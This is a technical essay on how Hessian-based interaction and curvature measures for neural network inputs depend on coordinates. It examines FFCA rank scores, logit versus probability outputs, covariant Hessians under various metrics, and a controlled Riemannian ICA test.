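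Take f = x with density (1 + 2x)/2 on [0, 1], which is three times as high at x = 1 as at x = 0. The rank is u = (x + x²)/2. The slope of f with respect to u is 2/(1 + 2x), which falls steadily from 2 to 2/3. Because ranks are uniformly distributed, the mean absolute second derivative is the total fall in the slope, 2 − 2/3 = 4/3. This linear function therefore has an Impact of 1 and a Non-linearity of 4/3. Conversely, f = (x + x²)/2 has zero Non-linearity in rank coordinates, because it equals u. For a normally distributed feature, the Non-linearity of f = x would be infinite, because the change in x for a given small change in rank grows without limit towards the tails.

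Interactions are less of a problem because the gradient term does not affect them. For two independent features, averaging the absolute mixed partial over ranks equals integrating |H_ij| over the full range of both features. If the mixed partial has the same sign throughout, this integral equals the size of the replacement difference between the lowest and highest values. The score would then weight rare and common values equally.

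All this assumes that FFCA differentiates with respect to ranks. The paper describes the rank transform but gives no chain rule for passing derivatives through it, and the gradient term seems to be missing from its reported scores. In one synthetic loan data set, annual income has an Impact of 18.13 and a Non-linearity of only 0.10. If the effect is linear in income, such a small ratio of Non-linearity to Impact in rank coordinates would require the density of incomes to be flat to within about 0.6%.

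There are at least two possible explanations. The code may take derivatives with respect to the network's own inputs, so that the ranking does not affect them. Or it may convert between ranks and feature values by linear interpolation between data points. That conversion has zero second derivative between the points, so automatic differentiation would return the tensor part without the gradient term, much as it returns a zero Hessian for a ReLU network. In either case, the published scores do not fully describe the function in rank coordinates.

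The scores can still be useful. On another synthetic data set, Najafi and colleagues used FFCA to analyse a small network, and it flagged the debt-to-income ratio as non-linear and two other features as interacting. Adding the square of the ratio and the product of the two features to a linear model raised the model's R², the share of variance explained, from 0.009 to 0.697. Coordinate dependence is no drawback when a high Non-linearity score is used, as here, to identify a feature that should be described differently. As in the Integrated Hessians benchmark, the formula for the labels used the same features as the scores.

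### Logits and probabilities

The choice of output can create interactions even when the input features stay fixed. Suppose a two-class network has the additive logit z = x₁ + x₂. With baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), every interaction score for the logit is zero. The probability 1/(1 + e^{−z}) is 0.5 at the baseline, 0.881 when one feature is present and 0.982 when both are. Its replacement difference is

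0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.28

and its Integrated Hessians score is about −0.07. The features appear to weaken each other because the probability has little room left to rise, as the output-rescaling rule implies.

The methods differ in which quantity they differentiate. *H-Sets* and FFCA differentiate logits. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a softmax output as their example of a model, and Zhang and colleagues allow either the classification score of the true class or the loss. Scores from these methods are comparable only if the user chooses the same quantity for each.

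One published finding passes a check for this effect. Janizek and colleagues found that negative adjectives interact positively in a language model trained to classify film reviews. They attribute this to saturation, since each further adjective adds less once the review is clearly negative. The model gave "a bad movie" a 0.9981 probability of being negative, which rose to 0.9984 after three more negative adjectives. Probabilities this close to 1 would flatten out in any model. But the corresponding log-odds, which have no upper limit, rose only from 6.26 to 6.44, so the saturation was already present in the logits before the softmax.

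### Questions about named features

A defender of interaction scores can reply that the choice of features is part of the question. A doctor who wants to know whether two drugs reinforce each other doesn't need to know how their sum interacts with their difference. Janizek and colleagues studied a network that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs and found a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin, which separate experimental data confirmed. Each drug is either present or absent, so the replacement difference compares four treatments that a laboratory could give.

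Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a result has meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline and the path. They want researchers to report these choices and propose a ten-item checklist. Input coordinates are not among the five choices that organize their survey, but they partly determine one of the five, the path, because a path that is straight in dollars is curved in log dollars.

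In their survey, Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The change from 0.50 to 0.46 in the worked example is small by comparison. For tabular data with a well-chosen baseline, the choice of attribution method will often matter more than the choice between dollars and log dollars.

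The defence is strong against coordinate changes that mix features, because these change the question, but weaker against componentwise changes. An applicant who asks how income and debt interact has named two features but no scale for either. Once the baseline is fixed, replacement differences and the Shapley-type indices built on them do not depend on the scale. In Integrated Hessians, the scale matters only for the choice of path, while the size of a raw mixed partial depends directly on the scale.

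For photographs, the defence also depends on who chose the features. Hardly anyone asks about two particular pixels, and resizing an image is enough to mix neighbouring ones. People are more likely to ask about parts of the scene, such as a bird's beak and the water behind it. Replacing whole regions with a baseline gives a difference that stays the same under any change of coordinates within the regions, including a change of colour space or a lossless resampling of each region.

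## Hessians corrected with a metric, and a controlled test

Replacement differences avoid the gradient term because they use no derivatives. Another approach is to keep the second derivatives and subtract the part that comes from the bending of the coordinates. This requires choosing which paths through the input space count as straight, and treating the same paths as straight when the coordinates change.

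### Connections and the covariant Hessian

A connection is a rule that specifies the straight paths. In coordinates x, it consists of d matrices Γ¹, …, Γᵈ at each input. The entries Γ^k_ij of these matrices are the Christoffel symbols. A moving point γ(t) follows a straight path if

γ_k″ + γ′ᵀΓ^kγ′ = 0 for every k

If every symbol is zero, the acceleration γ″ is zero and the straight paths are ordinary straight lines in x. Otherwise, the symbols determine a straight path's acceleration in these coordinates.

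By the chain rule, the second derivative of the output along any path is γ′ᵀHγ′ + ∇fᵀγ″. On a straight path the connection fixes γ″, and the second derivative becomes γ′ᵀCγ′, where

C = H − Σ_k (∂f/∂x_k) Γ^k

is the covariant Hessian. It measures how the output bends along straight paths. Relabelling the inputs changes neither these paths nor the outputs along them, so γ′ᵀCγ′ is the same in every coordinate system. At a critical point the correction is zero, and every connection gives the ordinary Hessian.

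Ghojogh (2026), in *Foundations of Riemannian Geometry for Riemannian Optimization*, derives the same kind of correction from a different definition, in which the Christoffel symbols describe how the coordinate directions change from point to point. Usually Γ^k_ij = Γ^k_ji, which leaves d²(d + 1)/2 separate symbols, or about 14.5 billion for a CIFAR-10 image. Computing C doesn't require storing them all, because C depends only on their combination with the gradient.

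Couto proves that C is symmetric for every f exactly when Γ^k_ij = Γ^k_ji, which holds for all the connections below. *Newton Matching for Generative Modeling* (2026) points out that the covariant Hessian depends on the chosen connection but does not need a metric.

### Cancelling the gradient term

Suppose a path has velocity w and acceleration a in the new coordinates y. In the old coordinates it has velocity Jw and acceleration Ja + q(w, w), where q is the acceleration vector from the size test. Substituting these into the condition for a straight path and solving for a gives the new Christoffel symbols:

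Γ̃^k = Σ_l (J⁻¹)_kl (JᵀΓ^lJ + ∇²φ_l)

The Christoffel symbols therefore break the tensor rule too, by a term that contains the second derivatives of φ. To find the correction in the new coordinates, multiply Γ̃^k by the new slope ∂f̃/∂y_k = Σ_m J_mk ∂f/∂x_m and add over k. The factors J and J⁻¹ cancel, which leaves

Σ_k (∂f̃/∂y_k) Γ̃^k = Jᵀ(Σ_l (∂f/∂x_l) Γ^l)J + Σ_l (∂f/∂x_l) ∇²φ_l

The last sum is the gradient term in H̃. Subtracting the whole expression from H̃ gives C̃ = JᵀCJ, so the covariant Hessian follows the tensor rule at every input. *Relativistic second gradient theory of continuous media* (2025), a paper on the physics of materials, includes a coordinate-free version of this result.

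We can check the correction on the function x₁x₂ at (2, 3). In logarithmic coordinates, its ordinary Hessian is (6, 6; 6, 6) and its gradient is (6, 6). If we still define straight lines by the x coordinates, where Γ = 0, the transformation rule gives Γ̃¹₁₁ = (1/x₁) × x₁ = 1. Γ̃²₂₂ is also 1, and all the other symbols are zero. The correction therefore subtracts 1 × 6 from each diagonal entry and leaves (0, 6; 6, 0), which equals JᵀHJ.

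We could instead treat lines in log x as straight. Then Γ̃ is zero, so the Hessian in log x needs no correction, but the Hessian in x does.

| Covariant Hessian of x₁x₂ at (2, 3) | Lines in x are straight | Lines in log x are straight |
|---|---|---|
| Written in x | (0, 1; 1, 0) | (3/2, 1; 1, 2/3) |
| Written in log x | (0, 6; 6, 0) | (6, 6; 6, 6) |
| Signature (n₊, n₋, n₀) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

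Within each column, the two matrices describe the same bilinear form and have the same signature. The two columns differ because one describes how the product changes when the features change by constant amounts, and the other describes how it changes when they grow by constant percentages.

The ordinary Hessian in any coordinate system is therefore the covariant Hessian for the connection that treats lines in those coordinates as straight. Not every connection arises in this way. *Extensions for Systems of Conservation Laws* (2011) states that coordinates in which the Christoffel symbols vanish throughout a neighbourhood exist exactly when the connection is symmetric and flat. On a sphere, where the straight paths are great circles, a choice of coordinates can make the symbols vanish at a given point but not throughout a neighbourhood of it.

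### Eigenvalues and lengths

Restoring the tensor rule does not make eigenvalues invariant. The eigenvalue equation Cv = λv sets two different kinds of object equal to each other, since v is a displacement and Cv changes with the coordinates as a gradient does. The blog post *The Invariance of the Hessian and Its Eigenvalues, Determinant, and Trace* describes this as a type mismatch. A metric G removes it, because G⁻¹ converts gradients into displacements. In new coordinates, G⁻¹C becomes

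(JᵀGJ)⁻¹(JᵀCJ) = J⁻¹(G⁻¹C)J

which has the same eigenvalues, trace and determinant as G⁻¹C.

A metric also supplies a connection. The Levi-Civita connection is the only symmetric connection that preserves lengths and angles, and its straight paths, called geodesics, are the shortest routes between nearby points. Its symbols are

Γ^k_ij = ½ Σ_m (G⁻¹)_km (∂G_im/∂x_j + ∂G_jm/∂x_i − ∂G_ij/∂x_m)

With ordinary distance in x, G = I and the symbols are zero. In logarithmic coordinates the same metric is diagonal with entries e^{2y₁} and e^{2y₂}. The formula then gives Γ̃¹₁₁ = Γ̃²₂₂ = 1, as before. The metric at (2, 3) has diagonal entries 4 and 9, so we can compare the possible calculations for x₁x₂:

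| Calculation in log x | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Hessian | 0 and 12 |
| Corrected with Γ only | −6 and 6 |
| Corrected with G⁻¹ only | 0 and 2.17 |
| Corrected with both | −1 and 1 |

Only the last row agrees with the eigenvalues in x.

Boundary curvature needs the same two corrections. The corrected formula replaces H with C and measures the tangent with G and the gradient with G⁻¹. For the boundary x₁x₂ = 6, it gives a curvature of size 0.256 at (2, 3) in both the original and logarithmic coordinates, even though the boundary is a straight line in logarithmic coordinates. Individual mixed partials still depend on the choice of features, even with both corrections.

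### From weights to inputs

Kristiadi and colleagues made these arguments for the weights of a network because they wanted measures of a minimum's sharpness that do not depend on the coordinates used for the weights. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the Christoffel term drops out and G⁻¹ is the only correction needed. But they derive the cancellation for arbitrary points in their appendix, and the derivation does not require the variables to be weights. It therefore applies unchanged to inputs, as do their proofs about the eigenvalues, trace and determinant. Several displayed equations omit the inverse on G, but this does not affect the results. They also say that their approach extends to the latent spaces of generative models.

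The simplification at a minimum does not carry over to input Hessians, because an image is rarely a critical point of a logit. Even for weights, the simplification is not always enough. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) treats sets of weights that compute the same function as a single point, and the Hessian on the resulting space includes a Christoffel correction. Picking one set of weights for each function and taking ordinary second derivatives among them generally omits this correction.

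The optimizer is one possible source of a metric in weight space. Plain gradient descent uses ordinary distance, whereas Adam rescales the update to each weight according to that weight's past gradients. When Kristiadi and colleagues included Adam's metric, they found that Adam reached much sharper minima than stochastic gradient descent. No optimizer updates a classifier's inputs in ordinary use, so a metric for input space has to come from somewhere else.

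### Pixel distance and the Fisher metric

The simplest metric is Euclidean distance between stored pixel values. Its Christoffel symbols are zero in pixel coordinates, so the covariant Hessian is the usual pixel Hessian. This metric is the natural choice for studying an attacker whose perturbations must stay inside a ball in pixel space.

A metric that measures ordinary distance in light intensity is just as easy to define. If we approximate the sRGB curve by L = s^2.2, this metric has one non-zero Christoffel symbol for each stored value s, equal to 1.2/s. The covariant Hessian is then zero in any coordinates for a loss that is linear in light intensity, but not for one that is linear in stored values. Which losses are flat therefore depends on which of the two pixel metrics we use, as it did with the two curvature penalties.

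The Fisher matrix F = AᵀMA, the Hessian of the KL divergence, is another candidate. It obeys the tensor rule, and standard software transforms it correctly without being given a metric. Kristiadi and colleagues warn that this does not hold for every approximation of F. The diagonal of F, for example, transforms correctly only under componentwise changes of coordinates.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), which concerns weights, makes a more principled argument for the Fisher metric. It calls the metric canonical because Čencov proved that it is the only metric on a family of probability distributions that stays the same when one replaces the data with a summary that loses no relevant information. But this uniqueness applies to distances between predictions, so the theorem gives no length for the many differences between images that leave the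 predictions unchanged.

F gives some directions length zero. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) studies the same matrix under the name "data information matrix" and proves that it is positive semidefinite, so some eigenvalues can be zero. For an image classifier with ten classes, at most nine are nonzero. F therefore has no inverse, but G⁻¹C and the formula for the Levi-Civita connection both require the metric to have one. *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations* (2022) also notes that this metric is almost always degenerate in machine learning, and studies the directions it gives length zero.

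A common repair is to add a small multiple of the identity, εI, which makes the metric depend on pixel distance again. In new coordinates the repaired metric becomes JᵀFJ + εJᵀJ, so a researcher who changes coordinates and then adds εI to JᵀFJ is using a different metric.

Even where F is invertible, it can remove the property that one hoped to measure. Take a two-class network with a single input and a logit z that always rises with the input. F equals p(1 − p) times the square of the logit's slope, and the coordinate u = 2 arcsin √p measures length under this metric. The corrected second derivative of the logit is therefore

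d²z/du² = (2p − 1)/(2p(1 − p))

The corrected value depends only on the prediction. At p = 0.9 it is 4.44 for every such network, whether the logit is linear or sharply curved.

### Metrics from an encoder

Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images look alike, and many researchers prefer distance between learned features. An encoder is a network h that turns an input into a list of features. If B is the Jacobian of h, the pullback metric G = BᵀB measures a small displacement of the input by how far it moves the features. *Beyond Unimodal Bases* (2026) states that, for smoothly invertible maps, the length of a curve in data space under this metric is the length of its image in latent space.

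Suppose that h is locally invertible, so that the features u = h(x) can serve as coordinates near the input. In these coordinates G is the identity and every Christoffel symbol is zero, so the covariant Hessian is the matrix of ordinary second derivatives with respect to u. Now consider a linear readout of the features,

f(x) = wᵀh(x) + c

The function f is linear in u, so its covariant Hessian is zero there and, by the tensor rule, in pixel coordinates as well. In x, the metric's Christoffel symbols are Γ^k = Σ_l (B⁻¹)_kl ∇²h_l, and the gradient of f is Bᵀw. The correction is therefore Σ_l w_l ∇²h_l, which equals the ordinary Hessian of f, so subtracting it leaves zero.

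Image classifiers usually end in a linear layer. By this result, if we used the map from the image to that layer's input as the encoder, and it were locally invertible, every logit would have zero covariant Hessian and every boundary between two classes would be flat. Even Poole and colleagues' boundaries, which were exponentially curved in the input's coordinates, would have zero curvature under this metric. This would hold for any weights in the earlier layers, trained or random, so we would know the answer before measuring the network, even though the metric transforms correctly.

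Real encoders usually have fewer features than the image has pixel values, so BᵀB is degenerate, like F. *A Review on Riemannian Metric Learning* (2025) explains that invertible maps give closed-form expressions for geodesics and related quantities but are hard to estimate in high dimensions, so researchers often use variational autoencoders, whose codes have fewer dimensions than the data.

Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, proposes to blend the pullback metric with ordinary distance:

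G = (1 − λ)I + λBᵀB, with λ between 0 and 1

The blend avoids the degeneracy but makes the answer depend on λ. This is easiest to see when the encoder has a single feature, the function f itself. The Levi-Civita formula then gives

C = H × (1 − λ)/((1 − λ) + λ‖∇f‖²)

The covariant Hessian is the pixel Hessian multiplied by a positive number, so the two have the same signature but different sizes. Srinivas and colleagues reported an average gradient norm of 19.7 for an ordinary ResNet-18. If f is the loss at an image with that gradient norm, the covariant Hessian is about 20% as large as the pixel Hessian when λ = 0.01 and about 0.3% as large when λ = 0.5.

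A metric built on an encoder's features also inherits the encoder's weaknesses. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses metrics to find changes to an image that would alter its classification. It argues that when the features come from a standard classifier, the metric shares that classifier's vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, so the shortest paths under it often lead to adversarial images.

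### Riemannian ICA

Cunningham's paper includes a controlled test of a corrected Hessian in independent component analysis (ICA). ICA tries to recover hidden sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from recordings of several people talking at once. Standard ICA assumes that each observation is a linear mixture of statistically independent sources. Nonlinear ICA allows nonlinear mixtures, but without further assumptions, many sets of sources can explain the same data.

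Here, the Hessian is that of the logarithm of the data's probability density. If the sources are independent, the log density is a sum of terms that each depend on one source, so its Hessian is diagonal in source coordinates. One can therefore look for sources by finding directions that make the Hessian diagonal. This is harder in arbitrary coordinates because the Hessian gains a gradient term and the density itself changes. For example, a density per dollar differs from a density per log dollar.

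Riemannian ICA (RICA) uses a metric to deal with both. It divides the density p by √det G, which gives a function ρ whose value at each point does not depend on the coordinates. It then combines the covariant Hessian of log ρ with the Ricci curvature, which measures how volumes near a point differ from those in flat space:

D = ∇²log ρ − ⅓ Ric

Here ∇² denotes the covariant Hessian. Both parts obey the tensor rule, so D does too.

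The Ricci term comes from the choice of local sources. RICA uses a base point x₀ and labels each nearby point by the initial velocity of the geodesic that reaches it from x₀ in one unit of time. In these normal coordinates, the metric at x₀ is the identity and its first derivatives are zero, so the covariant Hessian there is an ordinary Hessian. But on a curved space, some second derivatives of the metric are nonzero, and they contribute −⅓ Ric to the Hessian of the log density. D is therefore exactly the Hessian of the log density at x₀ in these coordinates.

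RICA next finds directions that are orthonormal under G and make D diagonal. These are eigenvectors of G⁻¹D. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the directions are unique apart from their order and signs. The recovered sources are the normal coordinates along these directions.

Cunningham tested this on four spaces with known geometry: a sphere, hyperbolic space, a flat torus, and the space of symmetric positive-definite (SPD) matrices, which includes most covariance matrices. The first three had 32 dimensions, and the 8 × 8 SPD matrices had 36. Each run drew 10,000 sets of independent sources from logistic distributions of different widths and mapped them along geodesics from the base point in random perpendicular directions. The results are averages over five sets of directions and five random seeds.

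The two baselines were FastICA, a standard linear method, and a nonlinear method that assumes the mixture preserves angles. Each score is the average absolute correlation between the true and recovered sources, after matching them up as well as possible.

| Space and coordinates | RICA | FastICA | Nonlinear ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, stereographic projection | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Sphere, position in surrounding space | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
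| Hyperbolic space, Poincaré ball | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Hyperbolic space, Lorentz coordinates | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Flat torus, angles | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Flat torus, sines and cosines | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| SPD matrices, entries of the matrix logarithm | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| SPD matrices, entries of the matrix | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

RICA recovered the sources perfectly in every row, while the scores of both baselines depended on the coordinates. With about 64 dimensions, RICA still scored 1.00 throughout, and FastICA scored 0.98 and 0.37 on the two versions of the torus.

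According to the paper's appendix, Cunningham ran RICA in only one coordinate system for each space, the first of each pair in the table. The score in the other system follows from the theory. Cunningham also took a shortcut in the reported runs, building D from the known distribution of the sources and the known directions, and then recovering those directions from D. Cunningham checked the shortcut against the full calculation wherever both were feasible, so the perfect scores support the algebra and the code. However, they don't show how well RICA would work if it had to estimate the density or the metric from data.

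Three of the four alternative descriptions use more numbers than the space has dimensions. Sines and cosines, for instance, describe a 32-dimensional torus with 64 numbers. The extra inputs may therefore explain part of the FastICA baseline's fall from 0.99 to 0.54. The SPD matrices give the cleanest comparison, because both descriptions use 36 numbers and a smooth, invertible map connects them. FastICA fell from 0.99 to 0.38 there.

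The test also provides little evidence about the Ricci term. A sphere and hyperbolic space each have the same curvature in every direction, so their Ricci tensors are multiples of the metric. On a flat torus, the Ricci tensor is zero. In all three spaces, the term therefore shifts every eigenvalue of G⁻¹D by the same amount and cannot change the recovered directions.

RICA failed when the sources were spread so widely that samples fell outside the region where geodesics from the base point can be inverted. It also failed when the eigenvalues were nearly equal, although it tolerated much smaller gaps between them than FastICA did.

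Applying the method to a real encoder would take a lot of computation. The pullback metric uses first derivatives of the encoder, its Christoffel symbols use second derivatives, and the Ricci curvature uses third derivatives. Cunningham considers this prohibitive for typical pretrained models. RICA also requires a formula for the log density. A researcher who only wants the covariant Hessian of a logit can leave out the Ricci term and stop at second derivatives.

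Most importantly for input Hessians, Cunningham supplied the same metric that had generated the data, so the experiment tests whether the answer is invariant given the right metric, not how to find that metric. Running RICA with a plausible but wrong metric would be a useful addition. FastICA's scores suggest that the choice of coordinates matters most. In the first coordinate system of each pair, FastICA scored 0.95 to 0.99 without any geometric correction, which Cunningham attributes to the samples staying close to the base point, where the mixing is nearly linear.

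### Whether a metric only moves the choice

A sceptic can object that all this exchanges an arbitrary choice of coordinates for an arbitrary choice of metric. The algebra supports the objection. At a regular point with gradient g, the connection

Γ^k = g_k(H − A)/‖g‖²

makes the covariant Hessian equal to any symmetric matrix A. Restricting ourselves to connections that come from metrics does not help, because ordinary distance in the coordinates that turned H into A produces the same result. Kristiadi and colleagues accept the underlying point. Every metric gives invariant results if one transforms it correctly, so they argue that invariance should not be the reason for preferring one metric to another.

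A metric, however, makes the choice explicit and can be transformed when the coordinates change. Suppose one laboratory stores images as sRGB values and another as light intensities. The eigenvalues of their ordinary Hessians will differ even for the same network and image. If both agree to measure distance in stored sRGB values, the second laboratory can transform the metric, compute Γ and obtain the same eigenvalues as the first. Any remaining disagreement is about which changes to an image should count as equally large, and people can give reasons for their answers.

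An explicit choice is also easier to test. When we subtract the Christoffel symbols of one connection from those of another, the second derivatives of φ cancel in the transformation rule, so the difference obeys the tensor rule. For two connections with symbols Γ and Γ′, the covariant Hessians differ by

C − C′ = Σ_k (∂f/∂x_k)(Γ′^k − Γ^k)

This difference is a combination of the slopes, so the size test applies to it. For the ordinary ResNet-18, switching from straight lines in stored values to straight lines in light intensity would change the covariant Hessian by at most about 5% of its largest eigenvalue, measured in stored values. The eigenvalues of G⁻¹C could change much more, because the two metrics assign very different lengths to changes in dark pixels.

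The reply is weakest when the metric comes from the network under study. If two classifiers are each measured with their own Fisher matrix or features, the metrics differ, and the pullback result shows that such a metric can make every logit look linear. A metric chosen independently of the networks allows a fair comparison. If that metric is ordinary distance in stored pixel values, the ordinary Hessian in those values is already the covariant Hessian, so researchers who use it only need to state their coordinates.
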